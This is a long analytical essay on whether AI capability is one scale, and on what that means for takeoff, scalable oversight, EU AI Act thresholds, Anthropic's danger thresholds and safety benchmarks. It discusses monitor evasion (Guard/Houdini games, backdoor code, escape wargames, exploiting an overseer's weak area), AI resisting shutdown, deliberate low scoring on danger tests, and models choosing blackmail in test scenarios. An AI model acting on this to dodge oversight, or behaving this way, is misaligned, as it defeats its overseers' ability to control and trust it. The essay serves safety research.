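In this table, work is measured in researcher-years and efficiency is the number of researchers a computer can run, so nothing in it is a unit of intelligence. The main assumption is that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. Yudkowsky cites the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and expects faster or better-designed minds to help more than additional ones.

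Research output per year can serve the same purpose if we specify what counts as output, such as new drugs or proofs of listed conjectures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could bring a century of technological progress in just a few years. This claim compares how long it would take to reach the same technology with and without AI, so it needs no unit of progress, but the two routes must be comparable. If AI brought 200 years of progress in mathematics but only 20 in medicine, we would have to weight the fields to call the total a century.

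Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how much to rely on quantities already measured. Hanson distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that measured trends, such as the growth of computing power, depend on who does the research, so they would change if much faster minds did it. Physical units make a forecast meaningful, but they don't guarantee that an old trend will continue.

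### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad accepts the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but objects to the assumption that it would grow very fast for a long time. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and lacks the strong evidence it needs. Good ideas become harder to find, single bottlenecks can slow a whole process, and resources and physical laws impose limits. He also points out that even exponential growth can be slow, since a thousandfold increase at 2% a year takes almost 350 years.

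Most of these objections don't depend on a scale of intelligence. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. And if the steps that take up nine tenths of a process's time become instantaneous while the rest stay the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

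Thorstad's example of computer chips supports his argument less clearly. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the research needed to sustain this rose eighteenfold. Over about 21 doublings, that means each took roughly 15% more research than the last. In the table above, progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last. If each doubling of computing power had also doubled the research effort, progress on chips would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. But faster computers don't automatically bring more laboratories or factories, so the objection about bottlenecks is stronger than the one about ideas.

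Another of Thorstad's objections does depend on units. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought at most linear gains in performance, including in Elo ratings for chess and Go. But a linear gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. If each doubling of computing power adds 70 points, for example, ten doublings multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 56.

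The same point counts against Thorstad's opponents. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, and Thorstad rightly asks in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A safer question is how much computing power a given level of performance requires. By Yudkowsky's figures, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 Elo points above IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. This comparison shows a large improvement in software without assuming that Elo points measure intelligence.

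Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence that small gains in intelligence lead to large gains in what designers can build. Chalmers points out that Alan Turing helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single early case, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but worse at designing machines. It is also unclear why the difference between Turing and an average person counts as "small" and the difference between a computer and nothing counts as "large", since the two differences have no common unit.

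### Any goal at any level of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. It matters for AI risk because it means a very capable system needn't have good goals. The thesis doesn't require a scale of intelligence, although the word "level" suggests one. Yudkowsky states it without levels, as the claim that there could be effective agents with almost any set of preferences.

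With ability profiles, we can say that almost any goal could be combined with any achievable profile. This is a stronger claim than the version with a single score, because some system with a score of 100 might have a given goal even if no system with a particular mix of strengths could have it.

Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a construction. If a system can work out how many paperclips each possible action would lead to, we can make an agent that seeks paperclips by having it take the action that leads to the most. To give the agent a different goal, we replace the question about paperclips with one about that goal. But a system that predicts factory output very well may be poor at predicting what makes people happy. If intelligence is a single scale, this problem doesn't arise, because a system that is good at one kind of prediction is good at the other. If a system instead has a profile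 of separate abilities, the construction works for a given goal only if the system can predict what would achieve it.

Thorstad mentions the suggestion that more intelligent systems might also reason better about morality, and so behave better if motivated to act on their conclusions. If moral reasoning is a separate ability, the suggestion needs evidence that moral reasoning improves with other abilities and that the systems would be motivated to act on it.

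In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) uses the orthogonality thesis to argue for a safer kind of AI. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can also serve limited ones, such as translating a document with a fixed amount of computing. An AI could translate superbly without wanting to preserve itself or acquire resources. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so we can't use it to predict which ones developers will build.

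### The case against a single dimension

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by Kevin Kelly in The Technium, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. We can't rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than us at most other things. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that are different from ours but not superior to them.

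Calling a machine smarter than people is not meaningless, because the claim is clearly true if the machine dominates every person. Kelly's more serious objection is that no such machine will exist. He argues that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will be worse than specialised ones at their own tasks. Similarly, no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task, even though machines as a group are stronger, faster and more precise.

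However, a machine can lose to specialised machines and still beat every person, because people face trade-offs too. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to this kind of argument, argues that the trade-offs that constrain human thinking don't limit artificial superintelligence. A collection of specialists can also act as one system if something passes each task to the right specialist. The collection dominates people if, on every task, some specialist is at least as good as the best person and, on at least one task, some specialist is better.

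Drexler, who gives the more developed alternative, expects superintelligence to come from a large set of AI services, including services that develop new ones, without any single agent that improves itself. He adds in a 2025 article for his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role" in such a system.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. People learn from their own experience, but a developer can use one system to train another, which then does its job without learning anything more. One system might therefore be the better learner and another the better translator, and a single level of intelligence can't describe both. Drexler still thinks automated research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Without a single dimension, we can't describe self-improvement as one mind rising through levels of intelligence, but technology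 can still improve itself.

### Risk arguments that name abilities

Many arguments about AI risk can avoid general intelligence by naming the abilities that would cause the trouble. Arbital lists properties that would make an AI system "advanced" enough to raise particular safety problems. For example, a system might resist being switched off if it had two of them:

- It knows that it is a computer with an off-switch, and that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone uses the switch.
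- It can plan backwards from its goals to actions across many different subjects.

This argument needs an order and a threshold for each ability, so that we can say whether a system has passed the threshold. The system's performance at chess or poetry doesn't matter. *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) calls an AI "sufficiently advanced" relative to a particular difficulty. The same system could be advanced enough to deceive its operators but not to design a weapon.

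Some of Arbital's thresholds don't compare the AI system with people, such as whether it knows about the off-switch. Others do, such as whether it can find strategies in some field that people wouldn't think of. These comparisons are limited to one field, so they don't require people and AI systems to share an overall scale. Arbital also mentions systems that could develop powerful new technology, such as molecular machines, and says this ability would matter regardless of how well they did at other things.

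A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that its discussions shift between extremely powerful systems and systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The reader recommends safety methods that work across a wide range of abilities. This is good advice if capability is uneven, because a system may cross one of these thresholds long before the others.

### Uneven capability and takeoff

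People noticed uneven, or "jagged", capability long before language models. Good wrote that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination (quoted at organism.earth). Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the modern version "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with humans across a range of cognitive abilities.

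Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to weigh all possible goals and environments. They add that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can put intelligences in a linear order. That is true, but exponential growth also requires meaningful ratios, or at least meaningful differences.

If AI's abilities are uneven, it could surpass people without ever being at "human level". Suppose a person scores 50 on both reasoning and vision, while successive AI systems score 70 and 10, then 90 and 40, then 99 and 60. The first two systems cannot be ranked against the person overall, because they score higher on reasoning but lower on vision. The third scores higher on both, yet no system before it resembled a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with warning that if we wait for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near,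 superintelligence may arrive before we expect it.

Uneven ability could also affect takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human abilities to far greater ones. Suppose that AI does part of the work of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed:

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
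| 99% | 100 times |

If AI goes from doing 90% of research work to doing 99%, research becomes ten times faster. A few weak abilities could therefore hold back progress for years, and research could speed up abruptly once they improved, even though an average score over all tasks might hardly change. The effect would be smaller if companies could move people to the remaining tasks and divide the work among them.

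Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better than AI at some things as long as the two have different architectures. If so, AI may never meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. An intelligence explosion could still happen, because AI research doesn't involve everything people can do, and weaknesses in other areas wouldn't necessarily slow AI's development.

### From one strength to another

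If a single scale covers every task, a system that is better than people at one task is at least as good as people at all the others. Anyone who accepts such a scale can go straight from "AI will be better than us at science" to "AI will be better than us at politics and war". Without the scale, that step needs an empirical premise.

Chalmers calls failures of this premise "correlation obstacles". For example, a self-improving AI programmer might remain poor at social problems. Chalmers thinks there will probably be enough correlation for an explosion to be interesting, but regards the amount as an open question. The correlations psychologists find between people's abilities are only weak evidence, since they needn't hold for artificial systems. The benchmark results are better evidence, but they are mixed. Abilities are strongly correlated across AI systems, but GPT-5.2 is much better than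 Gemini 3 Pro at poker and much worse at chess.

Arbital's list partly relies on the premise, because it describes general intelligence as the most obvious route to many of the abilities it names, especially those that developers didn't intend. An argument that a system will acquire all of these abilities together therefore needs evidence that they develop together, or that a system with some of them can build the rest.

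Without a single scale, reassuring arguments are weaker too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a bizarre failure on a simple task doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding abilities elsewhere, just as a high IQ test score doesn't show that it has them. A system that can't count the steaming mugs in a picture might still be better than any person at breaking into computers.

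## What oversight, safety thresholds and safety benchmarks assume

A system with uneven abilities is hard to supervise or regulate by one overall score. Yet single scores already guide research on how weaker systems can oversee stronger ones, rules about which systems need extra precautions, and attempts to separate progress in safety from progress in capability.

### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

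Many plans for controlling very advanced AI rely on trusted but weaker systems to check the work of stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would succeed, given the gap in general capability. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it:

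| Game | Guard's task | Houdini's task | Effect of higher general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | identify a hidden killer through discussion | stay hidden | both improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | judge which side is right | argue for one side | only Guards improve |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden flaw in a program | plant one that works | both improve, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | stop a fictional AI from escaping | escape | only Guards improve |

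Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues related these to a general rating from Chatbot Arena. They assume that a game rating stays flat until a model is good enough to play, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off once more capability no longer helps. Ratings in a simple counting game followed all three phases and stopped rising once models had found the winning strategy.

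At a gap of 400 general points, the estimated success rates for oversight were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

The gap in general capability doesn't determine the result even within one game. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched when both have a general rating of 1,000. The table shows the Guard's chance of winning when the Houdini is 400 points ahead:

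| General ratings (Guard, Houdini) | Both roles gain 1 game point per general point | Houdinis gain only half a point | Guards gain only half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,400 | 9% | 24% | 9% |
| 1,400 and 1,800 | 9% | 50% | 3% |
| 1,800 and 2,200 | 9% | 76% | 1% |

The same 400 points can therefore mean that oversight is hopeless or fairly safe. Applying the estimates to future systems assumes that the straight lines continue and that general points keep the same meaning.

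Engels and colleagues' most useful finding requires much weaker assumptions. If a newer model gains 100 points as a Guard and 40 as a Houdini, progress favours the Guard in that game. Both gains are measured on that game's scale, so the comparison holds however we stretch the general scale.

### Good checkers and blind spots

An overseer can be good at checking even if it is weaker overall. A simple program can verify mathematical proofs it could never have found. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. General capability hardly improved the Guards' performance, so a small model trained to find backdoors might be a better overseer than a large general one.

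Even a rating for one role can mix separate skills. Stronger Houdinis did better at Backdoor Code because their backdoors worked more often, and Guards found the working ones no harder to detect. Their higher ratings therefore reflected programming skill rather than skill at deception.

The opposite problem is an overseer that is stronger overall but weak in one area. Suppose one overseer catches 95% of misbehaviour in three areas and 20% in a fourth, while another catches 70% in all four. The first has the higher average, 76% to 70%. But if a system knows about the weak area and misbehaves only there, the first overseer catches 20% of its misbehaviour and the second catches 70%. An overseer's lowest score therefore matters more than its average when the system can choose where to misbehave.

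Combining overseers can help. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) describes human safety engineers' competence as a profile of five dimensions, on which no specialist dominates, and suggests teams whose members cover one another's gaps. A team of AI overseers could raise an alarm whenever any member does, but it would also raise more false alarms. If three overseers each flag 2% of harmless actions, independently of one another, the team flags about 6%.

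Engels and colleagues also study chains, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose the target is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general capability, and Guards have a 200-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general capability. If the first Guard oversees the target directly, it wins 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points, the Guard at each step wins about 43% of the time, and both Guards win about 18% of the time.

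Dividing a capability gap into equal steps requires an interval scale, but choosing a chain of overseers from existing systems requires only measured success rates. We can multiply the rates along each possible chain and pick the chain with the highest result. If A oversees C successfully 20% of the time, A oversees B 60% of the time and B oversees C 50% of the time, then oversight through B succeeds 30% of the time, which is better than direct oversight. If B oversees C's coding successfully only 10% of the time, A should check C's code directly.

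The drawback is the amount of testing. Engels and colleagues ran 50 wargames for each pairing of Guard and Houdini. With ten models in each role, that is 5,000 games, and testing ten areas separately would take 50,000. Another weakness, which more games wouldn't fix, is that the researchers told the models to act deceptively. Systems that were deceptive for their own reasons might behave differently.

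### "Match or exceed"

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

The definition is clear if capability has a single order, but otherwise it has several readings. Suppose the two most advanced models are A, which scores 90 on coding and 80 on vision, and B, which scores 80 on coding and 90 on vision. Two more models then appear. C scores 85 on both, and D scores 92 on coding and 30 on vision.

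| Possible meaning of "match or exceed" | Models that qualify |
|---|---|
| equals the best recorded score on every ability | none |
| is at least as good as A on both abilities, or as B on both | A, B |
| has an average at least as high as A's and B's | A, B, C |
| equals the best earlier score on at least one ability | A, B, D |
| is not dominated by A or B | A, B, C, D |

On the first reading, even the most advanced models don't qualify. The standard also moves when better models appear, so an older model may no longer match them, although it is as dangerous as before.

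The EU AI Act doesn't specify which of these readings applies. Under *Article 51*, a model can be classified as having systemic risk through technical assessments, including benchmarks, or through a European Commission decision that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission issued guidelines on 18 July 2025, which will probably change as the technology does, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the Commission keeps wide discretion to decide what counts as matching or exceeding the most advanced models.

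### Training compute as a stand-in

In practice, the law relies heavily on a simpler number, the amount of computation used in training. *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can contest this presumption but has to supply the evidence, and showing that it has reduced the model's risks isn't enough.

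Training compute can rank any two models, and developers can estimate it before training begins. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would take just over.

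Across 27 models without chat training in Ren and colleagues' data, compute had a rank correlation of 0.965 with a general capability score. But these models ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and differences that large are easy to detect. The correlation is weaker evidence about two models close to the threshold, where a better training method could outweigh a small difference in compute. *Article 51* allows for this by requiring the Commission to update the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve.

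*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring capability more directly by applying principal component analysis to a diverse set of benchmarks and using the result to identify high-impact capabilities. If regulators used only the first component, they could rank every model, but a new release by one company could shift the component's weights and so change another company's legal position. If they used several components, they would again have to decide what "match or exceed" means for a profile of scores.

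Even without a single scale, the definition clearly covers any model that is at least as good on every ability as a model already in the category. For other models, regulators could specify which abilities matter and test each one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that policymakers supplement capability thresholds, including compute thresholds, with evidence about how models behave and whether outsiders can check that behavior.

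### A threshold for each danger

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for different dangers. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report published with the model in September 2026, applies these among others:

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | treated as crossed |
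| Novel weapons | replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones | not crossed |
| Automated AI research | replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | not crossed |

Most of these thresholds require only that models be ordered on one ability, so nobody has to decide whether biology counts for more than programming. The result can also stay the same when two models swap ranks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on an older version of a virology test (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on an updated version (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic treats 0.221, the average score of human experts, as the notable level, and both models pass it on either version.

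Thresholds for specific abilities still involve judgement, because a threat such as weapons development requires several skills. Experts found Mythos 5.1 strong at reviewing literature but weak at original ideas and strategic judgement. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses kept it below the threshold for novel weapons, despite its strength in reviewing literature.

Anthropic's experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (3), and another gave it 0. Averaging these ratings to get 2 would assume equal steps between the levels. For the biologists, Anthropic reported the median, which requires only that the levels be ordered.

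Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, shows why separate thresholds are useful. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the report and was at or slightly above Mythos 5.1's level in AI research. But a version with reduced safety training was slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 at running a simulated covert influence campaign. Neither model is clearly ahead on all dangerous abilities, but Anthropic could still assess Opus 5.5 for each danger without ranking the two models overall.

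General capability still affects which tests Anthropic runs. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 directly against the AI research threshold because the model advanced the company's capability frontier, which two earlier models had not done. This uses general capability as an ordinal scale, and it risks missing a model that falls short of the frontier overall but is the best yet at AI research. Skipping a test is safer if an earlier model that passed it was at least as good at every skill relevant to the danger being tested.

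The reverse inference is more cautious. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons partly because it was generally more capable than models already in that category. If the inference is wrong, the result is an unnecessary precaution.

### A doubling in the pace of progress

The threshold for automated research requires the most from a scale. Its first condition, replacing Anthropic's researchers, is a comparison on one job. Its second is about speed. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, sets the danger point at "a doubling of the pace of progress" from the rate before AI contributed. Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached this point but was less confident of this than before.

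Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which it introduced in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To test for acceleration, Anthropic divides the slope of the recent trend by the slope of the earlier one, as Epoch AI does. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the starting point chosen for the recent trend.

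This ratio requires equal intervals, as does any claim that progress sped up. If a point above 140 represented half as much capability as a point below it, a rise from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next would be steady progress, even though the gain in points doubled.

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the public Epoch index, while Anthropic's version of the index showed a bend. Both use the same basic method, so the bend may depend on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic names as its greatest uncertainty.

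*Over eight months of progress in two* interprets the jump as at least half a year of normal progress in two months. This conversion takes the number of points gained and divides it by the earlier monthly rate, so it assumes that a point at the new level represents as much progress as a point at earlier levels.

The next model's result had the same problem, with more measurement error. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, against 158.9 for Mythos Preview about two months earlier, and Anthropic concluded that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. But the 95% interval for Mythos 5 ran from 157.3 to 165.4. Even if we treat the earlier score as exact, the interval is consistent with anything from a fall of about 10 points a year to a rise of about 39. Errors shared by both models would make the comparison somewhat more precise, but few benchmarks are hard enough to measure either model well.

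Anthropic doesn't treat the slope as an automatic trigger. When the ratio rose for Mythos Preview, it interviewed the researchers responsible and concluded that the gains came from human work. It also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, because research also needs computing power. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold uplift would speed it up by only about 30%.

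If a doubling in the pace of progress means that Anthropic builds in one year a system that would otherwise have taken two, it does not require a capability scale with equal intervals. To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, a company could give similar research projects to teams with and without AI help and record how long each team takes. Such trials would be expensive, and results from small projects might not hold for a whole company. But they would give evidence about whether AI caused an acceleration, which cannot be determined from the slope of capability scores over time.

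### Safety scores that track capability

Ren and colleagues use a single capability score to expose what they call "safetywashing", the presentation of improvements in capability as improvements in safety. A benchmark makes this easy if models score higher on it simply by becoming more capable.

To test for this, Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, and used each model's score on the first principal component as its general capability. This component explained 71% of the variance. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, on which a higher score always means safer:

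| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | gives answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Human Jailbreaks | resists tricks for obtaining harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
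| WMDP (biology) | lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The capability benchmarks themselves had an average correlation of 0.675, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA look much like additional capability tests.

The oversight research measured general capability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which have a rank correlation of 0.62 with the first component. If the scores are roughly normal, the two measures rank about 28% of pairs of models in opposite orders. The "general" gap between a Guard and a Houdini would often change, or even reverse, if the first component replaced Arena ratings.

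If capability has several dimensions, a low correlation with the first component doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety. Suppose eleven of the twelve capability benchmarks test reasoning, and a safety benchmark mostly tests an unrelated skill, such as following complicated instructions. The safety benchmark's correlation with the first component would be near zero, but a developer could still raise the safety score by improving that skill. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality.

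High correlations are more informative, but they don't prove that a benchmark has nothing to do with safety, because companies with the most computing power might also do the most safety training. To separate the effects of computing power and safety training, researchers could apply a safety method to one model and see whether its safety score rises while its capabilities stay the same. Ren and colleagues agree that holding the model constant can help, but they doubt that developers will keep to such a rule once a benchmark becomes popular.

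Another option is to predict each safety score from all the capability scores and study the variation they don't predict. This takes far more models. With 26 models and 12 capability benchmarks, replacing the capability scores with random numbers would still explain about 48% of the variance in a safety score, compared with about 6% with 200 models.

A better scoring method can sometimes directly remove the effect of capability from a benchmark score. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is about 0.05 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better because it is more accurate. Calibration error is zero for both, because each model's confidence matches its accuracy. In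 Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

### Safety has a profile too

Later work suggests that safety, like capability, is not a single quantity. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, InjecAgent tests whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm but second worst on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect low capability, since a model that fails at a harmful task looks safe even if it attempted the task.

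Whether a safety benchmark tracks capability can also depend on how it is scored. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that models recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge's official score has a more basic flaw, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

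More capability does not make models uniformly safer or more dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more often chose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (the correlation with avoiding them was −0.44). The samples were only 20 and 21 models, so the exact figures are uncertain. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a simpler reason to distinguish capability from safety: GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but it could also give help with weapons that GPT-2 could not.

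If we use average accuracy for R-Judge, nine of Wang and colleagues' 18 models are dominated on the three benchmarks. A developer who cares only about these forms of safety can therefore still rule out those nine without weighting the benchmarks. The choice among the other nine depends on the job. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails most needs to resist hidden instructions, while one that reviews other agents' work most needs to recognise unsafe behaviour.

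### The practical case for one number

A single index has advantages for safety work. It is simple enough to use in a law or company policy, and it can place a new model using whatever benchmark results are available. It also lasts longer than any single benchmark, because harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. This makes it useful for forecasting, as long as the forecast allows for uncertainty about the index's intervals.

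An index that averages many benchmarks is also hard to game by changing one score. If it averages 40 benchmarks, raising one score by 20 points raises the index by only half a point. Thresholds give developers a reason to score low instead. A developer might train a model to do badly on one virology test, but doing badly on 40 general benchmarks would put off customers.

Profiles can miss dangers because they include only those that somebody thought to test. Most abilities improve together, so a jump in a general index is a reason to look for new dangers even if no existing test has found one.

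Because of these advantages, evaluators can use an index to choose which models to test closely, then use ability-specific thresholds to decide what to do next. How well this works depends on the index cutoff. Suppose the index and a dangerous ability are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. If evaluators closely test only the top 10% of models on the index, they will test about 56% of the models in the top 10% for the dangerous ability. If they test the top 30%, they will test about 90% of them. The models they still miss will be specialists that are strong in the dangerous ability but have unremarkable overall scores.
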